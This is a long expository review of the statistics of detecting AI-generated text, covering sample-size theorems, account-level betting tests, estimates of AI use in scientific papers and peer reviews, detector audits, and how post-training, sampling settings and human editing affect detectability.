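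The second experiment did use a working detector, a logistic regression on word counts. Its AUROC rose from 73% when it judged one text to 97% when it judged two texts from the same source. That is a larger gain than a second text should normally bring. If the scores of human and AI texts followed bell curves of equal width, adding the scores of two independent texts would raise an AUROC of 73% to about 81%. Something else may have contributed to the extra gain, such as the same passages recurring in many of the pairs.

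Ready-made detectors improved with length as well. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the commercial detector ZeroGPT and two OpenAI detectors built on the RoBERTa language model. The AI text came from generators that included GPT-3.5-Turbo. The AUROC rose from around 50% for the shortest texts to around 90% for the longest. After a paraphrasing program rewrote the AI text, detection performance fell by roughly 15%, but it still improved with length.

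They also ran a test without any AI text, in which the task was to tell positive IMDb film reviews from negative ones. From the frequencies of single words, they calculated a highest possible AUROC of 0.585, yet simple classifiers given whole reviews exceeded 0.8 on new reviews. This is good evidence that weak clues in single words can add up to a strong one over a paragraph.

The figures for AI text are for models from 2023 or earlier. If AI and human writing differed less per word, detectors would need longer texts than these experiments used. Detection should still improve with length, since this follows mathematically whenever the sources differ and the detector picks up the difference.

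### When the sentences of a text depend on one another

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem that allows for dependence between sentences. It treats a text as independent groups of sentences, such as passages on separate topics. Within a group, each sentence depends on the average of the earlier ones with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. The number of samples required rises with ρ and with the size of the groups. When ρ is zero, this version reduces to the first theorem.

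The inequality behind this version's proof works only if the average dependence per sentence is below half the TV. For a 40-sentence essay on one topic and a TV of 0.05 per sentence, ρ would have to be below about 0.026. Consecutive sentences by one writer on one subject are surely more dependent than that, so the theorem gives no guarantee for such an essay when the sources are close.

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, handle dependence better. They let each token depend on everything before it, as it does in a real language model, and they test whether one particular model wrote the text. At each position, they take the token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, and subtract the average surprise that the model's probabilities imply at that position. If the model wrote the text, each difference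 has an expected value of zero given the preceding text, however strong the dependence. The probability that the average of these differences is far from zero then falls exponentially with length.

The average converges to a different value for text from another source, if that source is distinguishable. Radvand and colleagues prove that both error rates then fall exponentially as a single text gets longer, and that for some pairs of models, no test can make them fall faster. This is the strongest theoretical support for applying the argument to one essay.

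However, two sources can differ without being distinguishable in this sense. Suppose a model writes A and B equally often, while a person prefers A. All texts of As and Bs of the same length have the same probability under the model, so the test would fail however long the text was. The test also requires the probabilities of the suspected model. If the developer hides them, an investigator can estimate them by sampling from the model repeatedly. Estimates from 1,000 samples came close to the exact probabilities in most of the settings that Radvand and colleagues tried.

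### Many posts from one account

The leading example of Chakraborty and colleagues is a Twitter account with many posts. The abstract of *Position* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024), the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives two ways to get enough text, which are collecting more samples or using a longer sequence. An instructor with one essay can rely only on its length. Ghosal and colleagues concede that the amount of text available from a single source depends on the application.

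An account also needs a different test from a single post. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, consider a platform that bans an account as soon as a detector flags any of its posts. If the detector correctly classifies 99% of human posts, a person would have a 63% chance of being banned within 100 posts and a 99% chance within 500.

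Their alternative places a series of bets, starting with a wealth of 1. For each new post from the account being tested, the algorithm draws a text from a pool of human writing, scores both with an ordinary detector and bets on the difference. If the account's posts have the same average score as the pool, the bets are fair and the wealth doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, so a platform that waits for a wealth of 100 before flagging an account keeps its false positive rate to at most 1%, however many posts it examines. If the averages differ, the wealth eventually reaches 100, and it does so sooner when the gap is larger.

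The method needs neither h(x) nor m(x), which answers the objection that the ideal detector in the sample-size theorems needs both. *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing* (2022) addresses this objection more generally, for sources that an investigator knows only through examples. It shows that a test can succeed without enough examples to learn either distribution accurately, but only when the number of observed samples is far above 1/TV². At a TV of 0.05, that means far more than 400 posts, so someone with a single essay cannot use this approach.

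More text can also strengthen a wrong conclusion. Chen and Wang's guarantee assumes that a human account has the same average score as the human pool. If a person writes in a second language or on an unusual subject, and this slightly shifts the average score of their posts, the test will label the account as AI if it runs for long enough. The test detects a gap in either direction, so it would eventually flag even a person whose writing looks less like AI than the pool does.

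Mixed authorship also raises the number of posts an investigator needs. If a person writes half the posts on an automated account, and the investigator doesn't know which half, the TV per post halves, and in the worst case the investigator needs four times as many posts.

### Human-like passages and edited text

Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, apply similar arithmetic to text written entirely by a model. They argue that such text contains stretches that a person could have written, such as "Thank you for your letter." As evidence, they found sentences that appear in both the human and the AI texts in each of four datasets. The shares of matching sentences were generally small, but exact matches give only a lower limit on how much of the text is human-like.

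If α is the share of human-like sentences and TV measures the difference between the remaining AI sentences and human ones, the number of sentences required is of the order of

n ≈ 1/[(1 − α)² × TV²] × ln [1/(1 − AUROC)].

A sentence picked at random from the AI text is human-like with probability α, so its distribution differs from the human one by only (1 − α) × TV. The length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of that difference, so the text has to be four times as long if half the sentences are human-like, and a hundred times as long if 90% are. Wu and colleagues also prove a version for dependent sentences, using the weak-dependence assumption of Chakraborty and colleagues.

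Human-like sentences are an additional obstacle only if the total variation distance (TV) is measured without them. A TV measured on all of a model's sentences is already lower because of them, so applying the formula to it would count them twice.

The analysis suggests a way to improve detectors. Wu and colleagues run a detector on short stretches of a text, remove a limited number that it rates as almost certainly human, and run it again on the rest. On student essays, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, this raised an OpenAI detector's average true positive rate across six generators from 70% to 82%. On news articles, it did not change the average for another detector, RADAR.

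Edits can weaken detection more than human-like sentences do, because an editor can push the evidence away from AI authorship. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, model a text in which someone replaces each token with a fixed probability, and they find an exact threshold for that probability. Above it, the edited AI source can match some human writer perfectly, and the two error rates sum to at least 1 at every length, which is no better than guessing. Below it, there are tests whose miss rate falls exponentially with length while their FPR goes to zero.

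The boundary depends on the largest likelihood ratio of any single token in any context. This maximum is calculated separately against each human writer, and the smallest result is used. In the word example, the ratio is 1.1 for A, so the boundary is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. If an editor replaces one in eleven words, chosen at random, with B, the share of As falls from 55% to 50%, and no amount of text can then separate the sources. An editor who changes only As needs to alter just 5% of the words. A more varied population of human writers can lower the boundary further, since the edited text has to match only one of them.

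Li and colleagues also measured how edits affect real detectors, using AI passages of about 220 tokens from three recent open models. Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, caught 92% of the unedited passages at a target false positive rate of 5%. It caught 59% after Li and colleagues replaced a fifth of the text with human writing at random places. Limiting how strongly any one token could count in favour of a human author raised the detection rate to 86%. This limit slightly reduced the detection of unedited text for five of the seven detectors they tried.

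The test that reaches the boundary in theory requires knowing the range of human writers and the amount of editing, and an instructor knows neither. Li and colleagues also leave open how long a text must be for reliable detection below the boundary.

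## The view that collections can be judged and single documents cannot

Someone with thousands of documents by different people can't add up evidence about any one author, but can still ask how much of the collection is AI-written. Some researchers hold that statistics can measure this share even when no detector can judge a single document. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), a blog post about AI use in research, argues that detectors have a bad reputation because people mostly hear about them being used to judge individuals.

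### Mixture estimation

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treat a collection as a mixture of two sources,

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is the human source, Q is the AI source and α is the AI share. They choose the α that makes the whole collection most probable. For texts x₁ to xₙ, this is the α that gives the highest value of

Σ ln [(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

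Suppose an adjective appears in 2% of human sentences, 4% of AI sentences, and 2.4% of the sentences in a large collection. The observed rate is a fifth of the way from the human rate to the AI rate, so the most probable value of α, the share of sentences written by AI, is 20%. But the adjective is weak evidence about any particular sentence. A sentence that contains it has about a 33% chance of being AI-written, compared with just under 20% for a sentence without it.

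Liang and colleagues use all non-technical adjectives at once. They estimated P by counting how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of conference reviews from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They estimated Q by giving a language model the papers and the reviewing instructions, then counting the adjectives in the reviews it produced. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that each adjective is present or absent. This treats adjectives as independent, which they aren't, so the method has to be tested on collections with a known AI share.

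Liang and colleagues built such collections by mixing human and AI reviews, with AI shares from 0 to 25%. Their estimates of those shares were within 1.8 percentage points of the truth for two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and within 2.4 points for a robotics conference. They also tried three classifiers that judge texts one at a time. The best of these had errors of up to 6.2 points on familiar material and 11.2 points on unfamiliar material.

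In real ICLR reviews, the estimated share of AI-modified sentences (α) rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% for the 2024 conference. Reviews for the Nature journals showed no significant rise. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT proofread human reviews, the estimate hardly changed. When they had a model expand short human outlines into full reviews, the method counted the result as AI text. So α measures how much of the wording comes from a model, and reviewers may still have supplied all the judgments even when α is high.

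Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, extended the method to 1.1 million papers, with validation errors below 3.5 percentage points. They estimated that by September 2024, AI had modified 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. Their estimates for November 2022 were between 2.4% and 3.4% in four of the fields they studied. ChatGPT was unavailable for nearly all of that month, so these are probably almost entirely false positives.

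### Excess vocabulary

Mixture estimation requires researchers to generate the reference text for Q themselves, so they have to guess which models people use and how they prompt them. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) avoids this guess with a method adapted from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. It compares the share of abstracts that contain a word with the share expected from that word's earlier trend, without labeling any document as human or AI.

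Kobak and colleagues studied 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and found 379 style words whose use in 2024 was well above the trend. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had gone through a language model. Counting abstracts that contained any word from a set gave a higher minimum. A set of 291 rare words gave 13.6% and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%, for an average of 13.5%. The true share could be much higher, because a model can rewrite an abstract without using any of these words, and some of the abstracts it rewrote would have contained one anyway.

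An abstract that would have contained a word anyway can't add to the excess. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, therefore divide the excess by the share of texts that would otherwise have lacked the word:

AI share ≥ (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. That 17-point excess is a quarter of the 67% that would have lacked the word, so the AI share is at least 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then search for the set of words that gives the highest minimum share. With the best sets, nearly every AI-written text contains at least one of the words, so they use the minimum as an estimate of the AI share. In simulations with a known share, the estimate was off by less than 2 points.

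### A weak detector applied to one document and to 100,000

Suppose a detector flags 60% of AI documents and 40% of human ones, and 20% of a collection of 100,000 documents is AI-written. The detector flags 12,000 of the 20,000 AI documents and 32,000 of the 80,000 human ones. A flag therefore raises the probability that a document is AI-written from 20% to 27% (12,000/44,000). If every flagged document led to an accusation, nearly three in four accusations would be wrong.

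Yet the same flags can measure the AI share accurately. If all the documents were human, the flag rate would equal the FPR, and it rises in proportion to the AI share until it reaches the TPR. Therefore

AI share = (flag rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

In this case the flag rate is 44%, so the estimated share is (0.44 − 0.40)/(0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20. For 100,000 independent documents, the standard error of the flag rate is about 0.16 percentage points. Dividing by 0.60 − 0.40 multiplies this by five, so the estimated share has a standard error of 0.8 points and will usually fall within about 1.5 points of the truth. For 100 documents, the standard error of the estimated share is 25 points, and the estimate may be negative. The method works on large collections because the detector's random mistakes average out, which cannot happen with a single document.

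Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, use this formula, the Rogan-Gladen adjustment, to correct mixture estimates for papers on the preprint server arXiv. They first applied the mixture method to computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. It attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to language models, and they treat these shares as false positive rates. At the 13.1% rate, a raw estimate of 30% becomes about 19%. They also assume that the method misses no AI text. If it misses some, their corrected shares are too low.

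### How much writing is AI-assisted

The most recent estimates of AI use in academic writing are much higher than those from 2024, partly because they count different things. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers had some AI assistance in December 2025. A typical paper in their collection has about 5,000 words, and one AI-edited paragraph could be enough for the whole paper to count. Among random 255-word passages, the share with AI assistance was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. So most papers probably had some help from a model, but it doesn't follow that a model wrote most of their sentences.

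*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has the newest figures for peer review, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026. Some reviewers worked under a ban on language models, while others could use them for limited help, such as polishing their own text. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector that judges one document at a time. Pangram rated only 52.2% of the sampled reviews covered by the ban as human-written, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

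| Source | Texts | What the figure counts | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues | ICLR 2024 reviews | AI-modified sentences | 10.6% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | AI-modified sentences | 22.5% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | abstracts with AI assistance | at least 13.5% |
| Elazar and Antoniak | Computer science papers other than reviews, 2025 | AI papers, judged by title and abstract | 18.9% (mixture), 23.3% (Pangram) |
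| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers, December 2025 | papers with AI assistance anywhere | 89% |
| Kim and colleagues | ICML 2026 reviews under a ban | reviews not rated human-written | 47.8% |

In an anonymous survey, only 22.5% of the ICML reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. Others may have used one without admitting it, and the survey excluded reviewers the conference had already caught. Pangram may also have misjudged some human reviews. We can't tell from the two figures alone how much each of these contributed to the difference between them.

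A randomised part of the study gives better evidence about the ban's effect. Among reviewers who had agreed to work under either policy, Pangram rated 48.2% of reviews from those assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% from those assigned to the permissive policy. If its error rates were the same in both groups, the difference in flag rates equals the difference in AI shares multiplied by TPR − FPR. That multiplier can't exceed 1, so, apart from sampling error, the ban reduced AI use by at least 12.8 percentage points. The error rates may have differed somewhat, because reviewers allowed to polish their text may have used models more lightly.

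For another conference, ICLR 2026, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram's developer that about 21% of reviews were fully AI-generated. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) reports that more than half showed some AI involvement. Such counts depend heavily on how a detector classifies reviews that people wrote and AI then polished. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that its own counts probably miss many such reviews, but Kim and colleagues cite a study in which detectors often classified such reviews as AI-written.

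### Errors that more documents cannot correct

The flag-rate formula gives the right answer only if the error rates used in it are right. Suppose the detector's true FPR on the collection is 42%, not the assumed 40%. The flag rate becomes 45.6%, and the formula gives an AI share of 28% instead of the true 20%. With 100 documents, this 8-point error is small compared with the random error. With 100,000, it is about ten times the standard error, and collecting more documents only narrows the range around the wrong value of 28%.

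A mistaken TPR also causes a lasting error. If authors edit their AI drafts and the true TPR falls to 50%, the formula gives a share of 10%.

Convergence between AI and human writing makes these problems worse. If better models narrowed the gap between TPR and FPR from 20 points to 5, a standard error of 1 point would require about a million documents. An investigator might be able to collect that many, but a 2-point error in the FPR would turn a true share of 20% into an estimate of 52%, however large the collection.

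Word-frequency methods have the same weakness because they depend on an estimate of how people would write now without AI help. If people started using the adjective from the example in 2.4% of their own sentences, the mixture method would report an AI share of 20% in a collection with no AI text.

Human usage will probably drift for several reasons. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary, and Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this from direct use of a model. Holzwarth and colleagues mention early evidence of such borrowing in speech, and evidence that some writers now avoid words considered typical of AI. Research topics and the mix of authors from different countries also change. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found that some words associated with language models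 became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept rising. Authors may be avoiding the words that declined, or newer models may use them less.

Kobak and colleagues expect borrowing to have a much smaller and slower effect than direct use of models. That is plausible for the sudden change of 2023 and 2024, when hundreds of style words rose together, but the assumption becomes less reliable as the human baseline gets older. Holzwarth and colleagues project human usage forward from 2018–2022. They found that 95% of biomedical papers in 2025 contained at least one word from a set of 251, and they estimated an AI share of 68%. This implies that they expected about 84% of papers to contain one of these words without AI. If changes in people's own habits had raised that figure to 90%, the estimated AI share would fall to 50%. Their simulations don't test for this error because they give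 the method accurate human frequencies. Updating the baseline is difficult because researchers can rarely be sure that a large collection of academic writing from after 2022 is free of AI text.

A baseline may also fit some groups better than others. The mixture method's false positives in old review papers may reflect a style that was common in such papers long before ChatGPT. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) checks for this problem by estimating the AI share for each combination of country and field twice, once with a pooled human baseline and once with that group's own baseline. It also runs the test on publications from 2021, when there should be almost no AI text.

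The AI reference text can be equally misleading. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 that estimated AI shares of 35% and 18%. They attribute the difference to the researchers' choice of models and prompts. The 17-point gap is much larger than the errors of a few points in the validation tests by Liang and colleagues, who chose the models and prompts that produced the AI text in those tests.

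### Many authors and one author

The AI share of a collection by many authors doesn't show which of them used AI. If 20% of the sentences are AI-written, every author might have had a model rewrite a fifth of their text, or a fifth of the authors might have had it rewrite everything. *Return of the solo author* (2026), which uses α to study how scientists divide their work, notes that α does not capture whether individual authors have adopted AI.

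Many texts by one author can support a verdict on that author. Suppose an account is either entirely human or entirely AI, and the detector with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% judges 100 independent posts from it. A human account should get about 40 flags and an AI account about 60. Condemning every account with at least 50 flags would catch 98% of AI accounts and wrongly condemn 2.7% of human ones. If the 100 posts came from 100 different authors, the flags would give only a very rough estimate of the AI share and could not support a verdict on any one author.

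As with Chen and Wang's betting test, people with an unusual style risk being wrongly judged to have used AI. If the detector flags half of what someone writes without AI, the rule would produce that error 54% of the time. Such people don't cause a problem for an estimate of the AI share, as long as the average FPR includes them.

Some researchers apply the mixture method to single documents by treating each as a small collection of sentences. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, count a text as AI-assisted if its estimated α is above 0.15. By this standard, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers at the latest ICLR conference in their study were AI-assisted.

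A single review has so few sentences that its estimate can be very noisy. If a review had 30 independent sentences, and each gave evidence only as strong as the flag in the 60/40 example, an entirely human review would exceed the cut-off about 42% of the time. The adjectives in real reviews may give stronger or weaker evidence than this. But noise affects short reviews more than long papers, so it may explain part of the difference between the two percentages. It is less likely to explain another finding, that the share for reviews almost doubled in a year.

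### Stronger detectors and single documents

The mixture method of Liang and colleagues looks only at adjectives and ignores word order, grammar and the rest of the vocabulary, so it may fail on a single review even if another method would succeed. The adjectives in human and AI reviews could be close in distribution, like the merged tokens in the GPT-2 experiment, even if the complete reviews were easy to tell apart. Kobak and colleagues say that their analysis cannot identify individual AI-assisted abstracts, but that is a limitation of counting words across a collection.

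Liang and colleagues also cite the unstable performance of existing detectors, and their method beat the three classifiers they tested. But that comparison measured errors in the estimated share of AI text. A classifier with a badly placed threshold can get that share wrong and still give nearly all AI documents higher scores than human ones.

Pangram, which judges documents one at a time, flagged none of the computer science papers from 2020 to 2022 that Elazar and Antoniak tested, while the mixture method produced false positives among both review papers and other papers. This is evidence that Pangram has a low false positive rate on such papers, but it doesn't show how much AI text Pangram catches.

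If a detector had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and the AI share were again 20%, a flagged document would have a 96% probability of being AI-written. Collections would still be easier to judge than single documents, but a flag on one document would be strong evidence that AI wrote it. Whether single documents can be judged therefore depends on how accurate the best detectors are on text from current models, which can't be inferred from the weakness of word counts.

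## The view that models in use still write differently from people

An instructor needs a detector that works on the models students use now, whatever happens as models approach human writing. Some researchers and the companies that sell detectors argue that these models still write differently enough from people for a detector to judge a single passage. In *How does Pangram work?*, Aerts (2026) presents one such company's argument that a language model resembles a single author, and that its training has given it preferences, such as one for clear and helpful prose, that are hard to keep out of its writing.

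A working detector can test this view. By Le Cam's bound, the total variation distance (TV) between two sources is at least any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR). A good result therefore shows that the sources are far apart, even if m(x) and h(x) are unknown, but a poor result doesn't show that they are close.

### The University of Chicago audit

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, and an open-source classifier built on RoBERTa. Their human corpus has 1,992 passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Average length ranges from about 80 words for the Amazon reviews to about 970 for the novel excerpts. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet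 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length.

The table gives each detector's error rates when it flags every passage that scores at least 0.5 out of 1. The last column shows the range across the four models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
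| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

Ignoring sampling error, Pangram's results imply a total variation distance of at least 0.97 between human writing and the output of each of the four models. Kandasamy and colleagues' bound on a detector's two error rates then implies a KL divergence of at least 2.9 nats. Pinsker's inequality places no limit on detection at that level, so the argument from training doesn't show that these models' text is hard to detect.

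Pangram made no false flags in 1,992 passages, but its true FPR on such text could still be as high as 0.15%. The corpus may also make the task easier than it is for an instructor. Half of it comes from novels published before 2000, some so old that they lack full stops, and a current model's version could differ from that prose in ways it wouldn't from a student's essay. The novels can't explain the whole result, since Pangram did about as well on news and blogs.

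Jabarian and Imas also report error rates at the best threshold for each detector and genre. At those thresholds, Pangram missed at most 2% of the AI passages for any model and genre, and flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre. These error rates are a little too low, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested on. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, which no user could know in advance.

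A university that worries about false accusations would rather limit the false positive rate first and then see how much AI text the detector still catches. Jabarian and Imas call such a limit a policy cap. A cap of 0.5% allows nine false flags over the whole corpus. Pangram was the only detector that met this cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. Even at their strictest cap, 0.01%, which allows no false flags on a corpus of this size, Pangram missed only about 1% of the passages from most models. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the 0.5% cap only with a threshold above that range.

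Very short passages were harder to classify. About 8% of the corpus, or about 160 passages per model, had fewer than 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the short human passages as AI, depending on the genre. Outside news, it missed 0% to 7% of the short AI passages. It missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but the published rates fit a sample of only nine, so that is probably two misses. GPTZero missed 13% to 33% of Gemini's short passages. OriginalityAI rejected some short passages, and Jabarian and Imas left it out of this test.

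### Readers who recognise AI articles

Some people can tell AI writing from human writing without software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by people or AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro wrote the other half, each to the same title and subtitle as a human article. Some of the AI articles were then rewritten to disguise them.

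In a study by Russell and colleagues, four readers who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, did little better than guessing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, with high confidence. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing flagged, on average, 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones in the same first batch of 60. These five, who received no training or feedback, then judged four more batches. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once, when they took a piece by o1-pro for human writing. Pangram was the only detector in the study that came close to this accuracy.

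The experts most often pointed to words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", followed by formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. When judging text from o1-pro, they paid more attention to signs of a human writer, such as repeating "says" where a model would use "notes" or "explains".

An instructor grading alone is only one reader, however, and the individual experts were much less reliable than their majority vote. Over all 300 articles, their true positive rates ranged from 59% to 97% and their false positive rates from 1% to 12%. One expert relied too heavily on informality as a sign of human writing and caught only 17% of the o1-pro articles. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch with Claude's writing. Majority voting removes such errors only to the extent that readers make them on different articles.

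### Post-training and human style

A gap between AI and human writing can remain because developers train models to match human text only in the first stage of training, called pretraining, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model to produce answers that people, or other models used in place of people, rate highly.

A common form of post-training looks for the source m with the highest value of

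average reward − β × KL(m‖b),

where b is the base model and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. If r(x) is the reward for passage x, the solution is

m(x) = b(x) × exp[r(x)/β] / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose pretraining had succeeded completely, so that b equals h. The likelihood ratio m(x)/h(x) would be exp[r(x)/β]/Z, which rises with the reward. The best possible detector would simply flag the passages that raters like most.

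For example, suppose half of all human answers end with a tidy summary, and raters give those answers a reward of 1 and all others 0. With β at 0.25, the model would end 98% of its answers that way. A detector that relied on this habit alone would wrongly flag half the human answers. But if raters had ten such preferences, about independent features, a detector that required all ten features would catch 83% of the AI answers and flag only one human answer in 1,024. In practice, training reaches the solution only roughly, and features are seldom independent.

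*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Both kinds of model continued the same human-written openings from abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. The study kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original and filtered out base-model text that had broken down. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. The passages that matched a large collection of pre-2023 text word for word were longest in human writing, shorter in base-model writing and shortest in post-trained writing.

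Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found the same pattern in two model families. When Llama-3-8B continued human opening sentences, Pangram rated the base model's text 98.8% likely to be human on average, and the post-trained model's text 17.1%. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared style more widely and found that the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human range in English. Some texts written by a post-trained version of GPT-3.5 had nearly identical stylistic scores, though the scores of the human originals varied.

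Base-model text may still differ from human writing in ways that commercial detectors miss, because their developers mostly need to catch chatbots. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), which measures how the predictability of a text varies, classified base-model text with 97.33% accuracy in a test on 600 texts from eight model variants, and made no errors on some of the post-trained variants. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) likewise found that detectors tended to do better on general text after each round of a model's post-training, and linked this to less diverse output.

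If much of the gap between AI and human writing comes from post-training, a developer might narrow it by rewarding more varied, less polished prose, which would make detection harder.

### Narrower and more repetitive text

A model can be easy to detect even if a person could have written each of its passages. Suppose a model wrote only kinds of passage that together make up 1% of human writing, in the same relative proportions as people do. Each of its passages would have a likelihood ratio of 100. A detector that flagged all passages of those kinds would catch all the AI text and wrongly flag 1% of human writing.

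Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, offer evidence that AI text is narrow in this way. They used a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers and measured the distance between texts on a scale from 0 to 2. On average, AI texts were 0.30 apart, human texts were 0.47 apart, and a human text and an AI text were 1.60 apart. They trained the network to group some texts together and push others apart, which probably exaggerates the 1.60 figure. On a second dataset, which included disguised AI text, human texts were further from one another (0.87) than from AI texts (0.79).

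Zeng and colleagues therefore trained detectors to learn only the cluster of AI text and to treat anything outside it as human. On the first dataset, this gave an AUROC of 98.3%. But at the threshold that caught 95% of the AI text, the detector also flagged 8.9% of the human text, a false positive rate far too high for use at a university.

File compression gives a simpler measure, because a program such as gzip shortens a text more when the text repeats its patterns. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) reports that gzip compressed AI continuations more than human ones of about the same length, roughly 480 words. The gap grew with length. Human texts stopped becoming more compressible after about 20 sentences, while AI texts kept becoming more compressible. A long essay can therefore contain evidence of AI writing that no single sentence contains, because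 the evidence is how closely later sentences resemble earlier ones.

Hadad and colleagues found a weaker difference in social media posts. Reddit posts from before 2018 and posts on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, overlapped much more than the longer texts did. Compression is a crude score, so other detectors may do better on short posts, but results in the Chicago audit were also weaker on short passages.

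### Sampling settings

Text from the same model can also be easy or hard to detect, depending on how a program draws tokens from the model's probabilities. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) tested detectors on answers to 2,000 prompts from the small open model Llama-3.2-3B under 37 sampling settings. Some detectors had an AUROC of 0.99 under one setting and 0.01 under another.

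An AUROC of 0.01 means that the detector ranked AI text below human text 99% of the time, so reversing its scores would give 0.99. Many detectors rely on the assumption that human writing is more surprising to a language model than AI writing is. Dubois and colleagues measured this surprise as perplexity, which averaged about 14 for the human texts and ranged from under 3 to over 14,000 for the AI texts, depending on the setting. At the highest perplexities, the model often wrote nonsense that any reader could distinguish from a student's essay.

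AI text is harder to detect at settings between the extremes, where it is about as surprising as human text. A score based on surprise alone can't separate the two there, although one that uses vocabulary or structure might. A detector's test result at one setting therefore may not carry over to another.

### Rewritten abstracts and disguised text

The Chicago audit used text that a model had written in full. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, looked at lighter uses of AI and found many more misses. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. For each, Gemini 3 Flash produced a rewrite from the abstract alone, a rewrite that also drew on the article, and a new abstract based only on the article. The table covers the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when no author could have used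 a chatbot.

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten from the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Rewritten with the article as context | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| Written new from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

The first and last rows agree fairly well with the Chicago results, at least for Pangram. The middle rows come from a different source, where much of the content, and probably some of the wording, is still the author's. Even there the TV was at least about 0.64, and Pangram's AUROC for rewrites from the abstract alone was 0.98, so its scores separated the two groups better than its verdicts did. Karr and colleagues mainly object to the flags, because some institutions permit this kind of polishing.

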